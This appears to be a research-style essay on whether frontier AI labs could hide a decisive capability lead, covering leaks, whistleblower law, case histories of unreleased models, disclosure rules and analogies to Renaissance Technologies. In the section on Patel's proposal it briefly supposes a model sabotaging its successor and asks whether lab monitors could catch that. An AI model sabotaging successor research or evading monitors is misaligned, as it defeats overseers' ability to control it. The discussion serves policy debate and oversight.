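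California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for some staff. It protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even a legal one, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But an engineer outside safety work might not be protected, and a report to the attorney general would not by itself inform rivals or the public.

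Non-disparagement agreements forbid people to criticize a former employer, even when the criticism would reveal no trade secret. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign one and could cancel their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, expecting to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the practice that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the agreements, though not from their ordinary confidentiality duties.

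A lab could still rely on milder pressure. Researchers hold unvested shares and may want another job in their small industry, so they have good reason to keep quiet about a training method. But that might not stop someone who thinks the company is about to cause a catastrophe, especially if a reporter offers anonymity.

### Would AI shrink the circle?

People who think a lab could hide a decisive lead reply that it will need far fewer staff once AI does most of the research.

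So far, the labs' research staffs are growing quickly. Nolan's account of Zeki's August 2026 data, which cover 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, gives growth rates but no separate headcount for each lab. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Over four years, those rates would multiply Anthropic's staff by about 40, OpenAI's by 15 and DeepMind's by 2.6. Anthropic and OpenAI started small, and annual averages could hide a recent slowdown. But labs that already use AI for much of their programming are still hiring researchers, which is the opposite of what we would expect later if the argument is right.

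A lab could limit a secret to a few of its staff, for example by letting only 40 of its 3,000 researchers use its best model. Buck notes that labs keep some projects separate, but a model that speeds up everyone's research is most valuable when everyone can use it. Restricting it to 40 people would slow the work that makes the lead worth hiding, unless AI agents could do nearly all of that work.

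The Axios story allows a very rough estimate of the risk. If 5,000 people knew something about the two companies' unreleased models, 25 sources would be 0.5% of them, about half the leak rate assumed in earlier examples. If each person had a 0.5% chance of leaking, a secret shared with 1,000 people would have less than a 1% chance of staying secret, while one shared with 40 would have about an 82% chance. The 5,000 is a guess, and the people chosen for a small, trusted team would differ from the average employee. Even so, a lab would have to share a secret with far fewer people to make it much safer.

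Automation could also make leaks worse before it makes them rarer. Some researchers think their skills will command high pay only briefly, until AI can do the work, according to Axios. That gives them a reason to take a rival's offer now. Assembling a team also attracts attention. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab in July 2026, The Information reported within days that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

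### Why methods are easier to keep than the news

One departing researcher can tell a rival that a lab has made a capability gain, but a rival that wants to copy it may need to hire from several teams. Suppose the advance combines ten techniques, each known to a different team, and each team has a 20% chance of losing someone to a particular rival over six months. The rival then has an 89% chance of hiring at least one person and learning that something important has happened. On average it learns two of the ten techniques, and its chance of getting all ten is about one in ten million. Losing a senior researcher who understood the whole design would do much more damage, which is why DeepMind's longest restrictions apply to senior staff.

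Sometimes a method is simple enough to spread in one conversation, or for several labs to find independently. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. These laws describe how to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more data. DeepMind's paper informed everyone else, but it did not give away a lead over those two labs.

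OpenAI had more success keeping secret how it trained models to reason step by step before answering, the approach behind its o1 model. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it. If so, a frontier lab in California unknowingly kept an important method from its competitors, even though it had no non-competes and its staff gossiped with rivals.

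## How long labs have held models back, and how outsiders found out

In the best-documented cases, labs had a new model or system working for three months to more than a year and a half before outsiders could use anything like it. OpenAI announced GPT-4 and its first reasoning model, o1, on the day it released them, so both were officially secret until then. In more recent cases, the lab announced the model first and released it months later, if at all.

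| System | Working inside the lab | Leak before announcement | Announcement | Outside use | Delay to announcement | Delay to outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | Rumors | March 14, 2023 | Same day | 7 months | 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | By November 2023 | Press reports about "Q*", November 2023 | September 12, 2024 | Same day | At least 10 months | At least 10 months |
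| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | By about May 2024 | None known | May 14, 2025 | Selected cloud customers, December 2025 | At least 12 months | At least 19 months |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | By mid-July 2025 | None known | July 19, 2025 | Months later, if at all | Days | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026 | *Fortune* report, March 2026 | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 (a newer model of the same class) | 6 weeks | 15 weeks |

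The starting dates are not strictly comparable. GPT-4's delay is counted from the end of pretraining, which Buck puts about seven months before release. Mythos Preview's delays are counted from the day staff got an early version, after at least some post-training, so they would be longer if counted from the end of pretraining. The other three starting dates are the earliest by which outsiders can be sure the system worked.

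### From GPT-4 to the Olympiad

Some people began using GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, but Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot ran on GPT-4 only when OpenAI announced the model five weeks later.

News of o1 leaked early, but outsiders learned little from it. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). The system could reportedly solve mathematics problems at a grade-school level, which did not sound impressive. Altman called the report an "unfortunate leak" and gave no details. Most observers now take Q* to be an early form of o1, and Buck counts o1 as a secret that OpenAI kept for ten months. Rivals had heard throughout those months that OpenAI had something, but they still did not have the method.

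AlphaEvolve stayed secret the longest of the five. It uses Google's Gemini models to write programs, tests them automatically, and has the models improve the best ones. When Google DeepMind announced it, the company said that one of the resulting programs had been scheduling work in Google's data centers for more than a year. This is the clearest known case of a lab profiting from in-house use of an AI system it had not disclosed. However, the tool was useful but much less than a decisive lead, because DeepMind had described an earlier system built on the same basic idea in December 2023, and Google was already selling access to the underlying Gemini models.

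OpenAI disclosed an experimental model within days of its success on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It announced on July 19 that the model had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score two days later, so OpenAI would have gained little by waiting. The model may have been nearly as good for weeks before the contest. OpenAI said it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and it is unclear which later product, if any, contained the model.

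### How Mythos came out

Anthropic did not disclose Mythos Preview in its formal safety reports when staff began using it. According to Anthropic's system card, the strongest model in the company's most recent risk report was Claude Opus 4.6. Under a new version of its safety policy, dated the same day that staff got Mythos Preview, risk reports also cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of public ones. Anthropic may have needed more testing to decide whether Mythos Preview met that description.

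The news came out by accident in March, when someone found blog posts mentioning the model in a publicly accessible store of Anthropic's data and *Fortune* broke the story, as Nolan recounts. Staff had then been using the model for between five days and five weeks, probably closer to five weeks, since Nolan, writing on April 10, said the story broke "a few weeks ago". Anthropic did not mean to keep the model secret for long. It had already written posts about the model and announced it on April 7, so the leak brought the news forward by about five weeks at most.

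The public never got Mythos Preview itself. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 9 Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners. According to Anthropic (2026), these were two configurations of a new model. Fable 5 blocked requests in risky areas of biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases an older, weaker model answered them instead. After 15 weeks, customers could therefore use most of a Mythos-class model's abilities, but they could not freely use the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

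On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on July 1, about 18 weeks after staff had started using Mythos Preview.

Amodei later said that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. A Chinese lab had come close to Mythos in this area within about eight months, so the lead was not decisive.

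### Are the delays getting longer?

Labs seem to announce models sooner than they used to, after six weeks or less in the two newer cases compared with seven months or more in the three older ones. Buck thinks labs now release models sooner too, because competition has increased and OpenAI probably can't hold back a leading model for seven months anymore. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this view. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that it had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. If he meant the version released in June 2024, the public waited two to five months.

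In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 post, Kokotajlo guessed that delays of three to nine months were typical. The five delays to announcement average about six months, the middle of that range, but only GPT-4's falls within it. The average hides a large difference between the labs' older and newer habits. None of these cases can test his forecast for AGI.

The trend in how soon outsiders could use the models is harder to judge, and five cases are too few to establish one even with exact dates. Mythos-class models reached the public faster than GPT-4 did, but AlphaEvolve took much longer, and nobody outside OpenAI can confidently date the Olympiad model's release.

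A delay also hides more progress when research is faster. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, a 15-week delay leaves the public as far behind as a 30-week delay would have earlier, which is about the length of GPT-4's seven-month delay. Anthropic was probably moving more slowly than that when its staff began using Mythos Preview, so the gap then was probably smaller.

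### How the secrets ended

In all five cases the lab eventually announced the model. Two of the models had leaked first, one through people and one through a mistake with data. No regulator or investor is known to have publicly exposed any of the five.

Other secrets have come out by accident. AI Frontiers reports that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US federal cost-cutting body, leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. The damage an unreleased model does can also expose it, so a lab would have to contain the model as well as swear its employees to secrecy. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

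Break-ins are less likely to inform the public, because a thief who learns of a lead has even less reason to announce it than the company does. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the *New York Times* reported the breach more than a year later.

Rumors can also be wrong. In late November 2026, insiders passed around a story that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had not confirmed the story and that some experts thought some of the claims were overblown or based on errors. The Q* rumor in 2023 sounded similar and had a real advance behind it, but outsiders at the time could not have told it from a false rumor.

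### Showing the ability and keeping the model

Labs now sometimes publish what an internal model can do without releasing it. The largest example is OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts. They came from an unreleased model that got only one prompt for most problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers open for more than 150 years.

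These displays largely avoid Arrow's paradox of selling a secret. An investor or a job candidate can see that the proofs are right without learning how OpenAI trained the model. Rivals learn that such results are possible, but if they want to distill the model, a few hundred finished papers are a poor substitute for access to it.

A lab's display of a model, like a high leaderboard score, doesn't prove that the lab has nothing better. The display also doesn't show how long the lab has had the model.

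OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, shows a more general kind of progress. It gives the company's record of pretraining loss, measured on OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as the model gives a higher probability to what comes next. If that probability is typically 50%, the loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and it drops to about 0.51 when the probability rises to 60%.

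METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. If the faster pace held for eight months, the loss fell further in that time than in the previous four years.

This is strong evidence of a capability gain, although a given fall in loss does not always produce the same improvement at useful work. Outsiders cannot rerun the test without OpenAI's code and models. But OpenAI could have kept the figures to itself, and a lab hiding a decisive lead would hardly publish a chart from which outsiders could calculate a sevenfold acceleration. Mills reports that Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while because of his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide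 limits on AI development. A lab has a reason to show how fast it is moving if it wants such limits, and to keep quiet if it fears them.

### Where things stood in late 2026

The insiders who spoke to Mills in November described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Outsiders might still get products for science, mathematics or business built on the models, but not open access to the models themselves. A company could sell a great deal this way while its customers knew little about what the underlying model could do.

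On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. Some launches had already slipped, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic gave no end date, so the gap between internal and public access could grow well beyond the 15 weeks of the Mythos case.

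Anthropic also put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Telling rivals roughly when the next training run will start is unusually open, and it gives them a chance to catch up. The announcement is more credible because Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff into safety and security work, including some of the leaders of the teams that build its models.

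The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced that it was holding back a model, Nolan reported. If investors thought a lab had to keep releasing its best models to be worth owning, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading in a newly listed stock is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Neither rule would require the lab to tell the public about the model during the wait.

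### Who gets to know before the public

Of the main ways outsiders can learn about a lab's models, only California's SB 53 deals directly with internal use. It requires developers to send risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but exempts those summaries from public records requests. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model only when they make it available to others.

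A quarterly report could easily miss a short secret. Mythos Preview went unannounced for 42 days. If a lab files every 91 days and a 42-day secret begins at a random point in the cycle, there is a 54% chance it will end before the next report is due. A secret lasting more than three months would include at least one deadline, but by then, on Kokotajlo's forecast, a lab might be well into automating its research.

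The federal government usually learns about models because labs want to release them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's limited initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A lab that never intended to release its model might not have to take part. The public learns little either way. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

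Embedded evaluators could find out about a held-back model much sooner, because they work inside the labs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights. The four organizations embedded at OpenAI each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

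These terms let evaluators tell the public roughly how large a gain is without saying how the lab achieved it. In November, for example, METR published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Such a disclosure is probably enough to alert rivals and governments to a decisive lead. But a requested delay could matter a great deal if AI had sped up the lab's research.

The arrangements are also voluntary. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that a White House accord has advocated similar steps across the industry. Until a law requires embedded evaluators, a lab with something to hide could end their access. Suddenly ending METR's access would alarm people, so a lab planning for secrecy would do better never to let evaluators in, or to keep the agreed scope narrow from the start.

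### Should the public get the model first?

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes closing the gap with a law that would bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Labs could still take as long as they needed to add safeguards before release. They could also make the public version refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work.

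The Mythos case shows how much the rules would differ. The table assumes that the waiting periods start on February 24, when staff first got the model, and counts Fable 5 as the model's public release. Training ended somewhat earlier, so the dates for Anthropic's and Amodei's rules are slightly too late.

| Rule | Earliest date for building a successor | Head start over public release |
|---|---|---|
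| No wait | February 24 | 105 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | March 10 | 91 days |
| A 90-day wait, as Amodei suggests | May 25 | 15 days |
| 90 days of public use first, as Patel proposes | September 7 | None |

A fixed wait slows a lab down without giving it any reason to release the model. A lab under Amodei's rule could wait 90 days and then use the model in secret for a year. Patel's rule would reward early release, because each week the lab delayed making the model public would also delay the work it most wants the model to do by a week. If enforced, Patel's rule would also make a secret intelligence explosion almost impossible.

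Otherwise, Patel expects the gap to widen. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't speed up research, such as building filters and interfaces, dealing with cloud partners and lawyers, and training the model to make slides. Releases may also provoke governments once each new model threatens another group of jobs. Like Stix and colleagues, he expects sales to the public to matter less as AI research becomes the best use of a model.

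Patel cites a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund, as evidence that this is already happening. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, according to a passage quoted in AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026).

His main argument for the rule is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor. He argues that if a lab's monitors cannot catch a user getting help with a bioweapon, the lab cannot expect to catch a model sabotaging the next one. Anthropic partly agrees. A spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

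The argument works better for models that might act against their developers than for models that outsiders might misuse. A lab can be fairly sure that its own engineers won't ask a model to help make a bioweapon, but it can't be sure that none of a hundred million customers will. So it could be reasonable to use a model for supervised research before its misuse filters are ready for the public. Patel is right that internal research and public release both depend on good monitoring, but public release also needs protections against hostile users, which internal research mostly doesn't need.

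Holding a model back can also give other people time to prepare. AI Frontiers suggests using the period before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms fix flaws that attackers could later find with the public model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview by giving it to about 40 organizations first. This is a good reason to delay release, but not to keep the model secret, because the defenders have to know about it.

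AdamYedidia finds most of Patel's essay convincing but doubts that 90 trouble-free days of public use would be much evidence that a model is safe for building successors. Patel's exception strengthens this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do frontier AI research, public use will show little about how the model behaves when it does that research. Public use would still show outsiders roughly how capable the model is in other areas, which matters more for detecting a decisive lead.

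### Secrets that never reach the table

The table of delays includes only secrets that eventually came out. Its five cases show that labs have kept useful systems quiet for about a year, but they aren't evidence that longer secrets are rare. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by Stix and colleagues, says that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

Even the delays in the table depend on what labs chose to reveal. Outsiders know that AlphaEvolve had been useful for over a year because Google mentioned it in the announcement. Without that statement, the table would list its delay as zero. OpenAI has not said when its Olympiad model first reached gold-medal standard, so the table's figure of a few days may be far too low.

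The problem is worst for recent models. In December 2026, a model that began working in December 2025 can appear in the table only if outsiders learned of it within a year. Suppose labs keep a third of their models secret for one month, a third for six months and a third for 18 months. Among models more than 18 months old, outsiders would know about all three kinds, and the average delay would be 8.3 months. Among models a year old, they would know about only the two shorter kinds, and the average would be 3.5 months. Delays would appear to have fallen by more than half, even though labs were keeping models secret for just as long as before.

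The recent fall in announcement times could be partly an illusion of this kind. Labs probably have changed how they announce models, since Anthropic and OpenAI have openly described several that they had not released. But a fair count of the secrets that began in 2026 won't be possible until at least 2028, and it will leave out any that are still secret then.

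## Renaissance Technologies and other firms that kept a profitable edge secret

The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies is the obvious model for a lab that wanted to keep a lead secret, because it has protected its trading methods for more than three decades, while the longest well-documented secrets in AI lasted a year or so. But Renaissance never hid how well it was doing, so its record is good evidence that a lab could protect a method and much weaker evidence that a lab could hide a lead.

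### The Medallion fund

James Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker, built Renaissance on Long Island and started its main fund, Medallion, in 1988. The firm's computers search market data for patterns that predict prices slightly better than chance. Medallion trades on many of these patterns at once, holding positions for seconds to months.

Medallion earned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading gains, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). A review of the book in Physics World puts the total at $105 billion and the average return after fees at 39%. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that the finance professor Bradford Cornell found the fund had not lost money before fees in any of those 31 years. Cornell calculated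 that $100 invested at the start and compounded at the returns before fees would have grown to almost $400 million.

No investor could have compounded these returns, because Medallion pays out its profits every six months. Simons decided early on that too much money would ruin the returns, since large trades move prices against the trader. If profits were reinvested at 66% a year, $10 billion would become about $1.6 trillion in a decade, far more than the fund could have used. In 2016, Bloomberg's *How Renaissance’s Medallion Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* put the fund's size cap at $9 billion to $10 billion. By 2021, Medallion managed about $15 billion.

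Renaissance therefore had little need for outside money. It closed its best-performing fund to new outside investors in 1993 and removed nearly all the remaining ones in 2005. It still runs other funds for outsiders, which held about $26 billion in 2016 and have done much less well. A lab that sold its second-best model and kept the best for itself would be doing something similar.

### Why the method stayed inside

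Renaissance has only about 300 employees, and they sign thirty-page nondisclosure agreements that bind them even after they retire. About 100 of them own part of the firm. A quarter of each person's pay goes into Medallion and stays there for four years.

Leaving is also expensive. According to the Department of Labor's *Proposed Exemptions From Certain Prohibited Transaction Restrictions* (2012), only seven people, all founders or other owners, could stay invested in Medallion after they stopped working at Renaissance. An employee with $20 million in the fund would earn $7.8 million a year at a 39% return, but $1.6 million at 8% elsewhere. Quitting would cost that employee about $6 million a year, on top of the lost salary.

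Renaissance keeps few secrets inside the firm. Bloomberg reports that anyone can work on any part of the system and that researchers discuss new ideas at a meeting every Tuesday. Simons thought that people worked better when they knew what their colleagues were doing. Renaissance thus avoided slowing its research by restricting a secret to a small team.

The method is also hard for a departing employee to take to a rival. Renaissance's Peter Brown once described a signal based on the French market being less likely to rise when Paris was cloudy. It was right only slightly more than half the time, so it made little money by itself. A fund that follows the majority of 1,001 independent signals, each right 51% of the time, will be right about 74% of the time. A researcher who leaves with 11 of those signals will be right about 53% of the time. Real signals overlap, which would narrow the difference,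 but a rival would still need most of the system to get most of the benefit.

At the 1% leak rate used earlier, 300 people would have only about a 5% chance of keeping a secret. Renaissance did much better, so pay and contracts can probably keep the rate well below 1%, at least for a complicated method. However, Renaissance is famous partly because its secret lasted, and few people write about funds whose best ideas leaked early.

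Despite the agreements, more than thirty current and former employees spoke to Zuckerman, some at considerable personal risk. They described the firm's history and its breakthroughs, but there is no sign that anyone has rebuilt Medallion from what they said.

### What the disputes revealed

Renaissance's most serious known scare over its secrets began in 2003, when two researchers, Alexander Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, left for Millennium, a rival hedge fund group. Renaissance sued them that December for taking its trade secrets. They responded by accusing Renaissance of breaking securities law, and in 2007 a judge refused to keep those accusations out of the case.

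Burton and Teitelbaum (2007), reproduced in *Algorithm wars*, reported that the judge's order was heavily redacted but described parts of three alleged strategies. Volfbeyn said his superiors had told him to write a program to extract confidential information from POSIT, a private system for matching share orders. He said that he refused, that a colleague took over the project, and that Renaissance used the strategy until POSIT's operator took countermeasures. The second strategy involved limit orders, instructions to trade only at a given price or better. The two men called the third, which used swaps, "a massive scam". Renaissance denied the claims and called them a smokescreen.

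Millennium paid Renaissance $20 million in 2007 and fired both men, according to *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), a notice from Renaissance's law firm, Cravath. Renaissance settled with the researchers confidentially a year later. Millennium's payment came about four years after the men had left Renaissance and was less than Medallion later made in an average trading day. If they did take anything valuable, that was late and small compensation.

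Outsiders learned more from a tax dispute. From 2005, Medallion bought options from banks instead of owning shares directly. The value of each option depended on a basket of shares, and Renaissance told the bank which shares to trade. This let the fund borrow heavily and treat profits on very brief trades as long-term gains, which are taxed at a lower rate. A Senate subcommittee described the arrangement in 2014 and said it had helped Renaissance's executives avoid more than $6 billion in tax. In September 2021, current and former executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion, and Simons another $670 million, according to Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay*.

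The case revealed how Medallion borrowed and how it reported its profits, but not how it chose its trades. The banks carried out Renaissance's instructions, so they must have seen many of those trades, but apparently that was not enough for them to copy the method. A lab selling access to a model has less protection, because rivals can train their own models to imitate its outputs.

Renaissance disclosed its returns because its employees wanted to put their retirement savings into Medallion, which required government permission. In its application, the firm said the fund had returned an average of 71.88% a year before fees from 1994 to 2013, and the government published the figure in the Federal Register (2014). The figure supports Zuckerman's numbers, which AIER considered mysterious because only regulators and auditors had access to the firm's books.

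The financial press has been reporting Medallion's extraordinary returns since at least 2000. Competitors knew roughly how far ahead Renaissance was and that it used statistics and powerful computers. Many tried the same approach, and in 2007 Simons told investors in one of the firm's other funds that competitors undoubtedly shared some of its signals. Medallion's rivals knew about its lead for decades and still failed to catch up, which suggests that an AI lab with a good enough method might not need to hide its lead from competitors.

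### How three other secrets ended

Jane Street, a firm that trades with its own money, had a secret that was much easier to reveal. In April 2024 it sued Millennium and two traders who had recently moved there, accusing them of taking an "immensely valuable" strategy. Jane Street blacked out most of the description in its complaint, but a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved options in India and had made $1 billion in 2023, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft*.

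The traders denied using any trade secrets. The judge doubted that there were any, but for the time being he let Jane Street describe the alleged secrets only to the court and outside lawyers, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute*. Millennium argued that Jane Street had suffered no harm, because its profits in India had reached a record since the traders left. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the two firms settled that December, while they were exchanging evidence that could have made more of their business public.

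By then competitors knew which market to study, and so did India's securities regulator, which began looking into Jane Street after press reports about the lawsuit. In July 2025 the regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating an Indian share index, temporarily barred it from the market and ordered it to deposit about $570 million. Jane Street denied wrongdoing. Renaissance could reveal its success without revealing much else, but a large part of Jane Street's secret was which market its profits came from. An AI lab's lead could be more like Jane Street's if the main secret was that a particular approach worked.

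Google voluntarily revealed its secret in May 2016, when it announced that it had designed its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and had been using them in its data centers for more than a year. Two months earlier, the chips had run AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, while a worldwide audience watched without knowing that the hardware existed. Google later published the chip's design and began renting TPUs to cloud customers.

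Google kept the chips quiet for a year even though it had tens of thousands of employees and relied on an outside manufacturer, so a company does not have to be small to keep a project secret for that long. Secrecy was easier because the chips made money by reducing the cost of running Google's existing services, as AlphaEvolve did a decade later. However, the chips gave Google nothing close to a decisive lead, so outsiders had less reason to look for them.

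The chemical company DuPont kept its process for making titanium dioxide secret for much longer, while selling the product openly. DuPont was the leading maker of this white pigment, which is used in paint, plastics and paper, and had been refining the process since the 1940s. Customers could analyze the pigment, but they could not learn from it how to build an efficient factory. Walter Liew, a California businessman, got the information from former DuPont engineers and sold it to Chinese state-owned companies for more than $20 million. A jury convicted him in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

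One of those engineers left DuPont in 1991, and his knowledge was still worth buying nearly two decades later. Knowledge of AI methods loses its value much faster, so a lab would need its former staff to stay quiet for only months or a few years.

### Which conditions a frontier lab could meet

Renaissance's secret lasted because the firm had a small staff, no customers for its best product, and no need for outside capital, and it could make money without revealing its methods.

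Frontier labs employ thousands of people, so they don't meet the first condition, though AI may eventually let them work with far fewer. They could copy some of Renaissance's terms, such as deferred pay, but a researcher who leaves a lab normally keeps any vested shares. The lab's lead may even make those shares more valuable after the researcher joins a rival. Renaissance, by contrast, can take away a departing employee's investment. It also operates in New York, where courts, unlike California's, enforce reasonable non-compete agreements.

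A lab could partly meet the second condition by selling only its second-best model. Renaissance's outside investors accept funds that perform worse than Medallion, perhaps because they can't buy anything better from the firm, but a lab's customers can go to its competitors.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. More capital would have hurt Medallion, but it helps an AI lab train better models. Medallion's total trading gains from 1988 to 2018 would cover Anthropic's existing contracts for only about 15 months from October 2026. Anthropic could probably go several years without raising more capital, which is long enough to keep a lead secret for a short time, but Medallion has not needed outside capital for more than 20 years.

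Whether a lab could meet the fourth condition depends on how it makes money. Most of the market can't tell which trades are Medallion's, but a lab that sells access to its model lets customers and rivals test it. The lab could avoid this by using the model only in-house, if that earned enough.

Renaissance also benefited because few people felt threatened by its success. Competitors envied it and the government wanted more tax, but nobody talked of nationalizing it. The limit on Medallion's size also kept its advantage from growing indefinitely. A decisive lead in AI might keep growing, and news of it could bring a much stronger reaction. The lab might therefore have to hide its success as well as its method. Renaissance never managed to hide its success and had little reason to try.

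### A trading firm that published its models

A firm that could keep a secret may still decide not to. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund firm that trades using AI, met several of these conditions when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, started the AI lab DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek had a small staff, High-Flyer's money, no outside investors to impress, and access to about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips that High-Flyer had bought before US export controls. Liang said its main constraint was access to chips, not money.

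DeepSeek nevertheless published detailed papers and let anyone download its models. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out, DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, with a paper explaining how it had trained it. The paper gave other developers a working method for training a reasoning model, which OpenAI had not given them.

Liang explained his reasons in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He thought that keeping a disruptive technology closed gave only a temporary advantage, and pointed out that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept learning. He said that the company lost little by publishing, that engineers found it rewarding to see others build on their work, and that the respect publishing earned helped attract talent. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute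 original research instead of always following others.

These reasons suited DeepSeek, which was still behind the leaders. It had less to lose by publishing, and more to gain from being noticed, than a lab with a decisive lead would. Liang has been less open about High-Flyer's trading models, which would make less money if other funds copied them.

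## Could a lab profit from its lead by using it only in-house?

In-house use could make a hidden lead very valuable, but it probably couldn't cover a frontier lab's costs. Trading, drug discovery and cost savings bring in too little or take too long, and faster AI research brings in nothing until the lab sells something. The most profitable way to keep a lead secret is probably to reserve the best model for research and sell older ones to pay for computing power.

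### The choice an owner faces

A chip that is answering customers' questions can't run the lab's own experiments at the same time. The chip costs the same either way, so the lab only has to compare what it gets from each use. For one unit of computing power, let *r* be what the lab expects to gain from in-house use, *p* what customers would pay for the unit's output, and *d* the future profit the lab would lose because the sale helped its rivals. In-house use wins when

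*r* > *p* − *d*.

At Anthropic's gross margin of about 75%, customers pay $4 for work that costs $1 to serve. If selling that work reduces the lab's future profit by $0.50, using the same capacity in-house has to return more than $3.50 to be more profitable than selling. If rivals could distill the model and the loss were $2, in-house use would only have to return more than $2.

When a lab uses its computing capacity in-house, it gives up the full market price only if customers are waiting to buy that capacity. It loses no revenue by using chips that would otherwise sit idle at night. Returns from both research and sales fall as the lab does more of them, since it runs its most promising experiments first and has to cut prices to sell much more. So most labs will split their computing power between research and sales.

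Labs seem to move computing power to the next-best use when they can't use it for the best one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) reports that within a week of new security rules restricting work on Astra in August, the computing power allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

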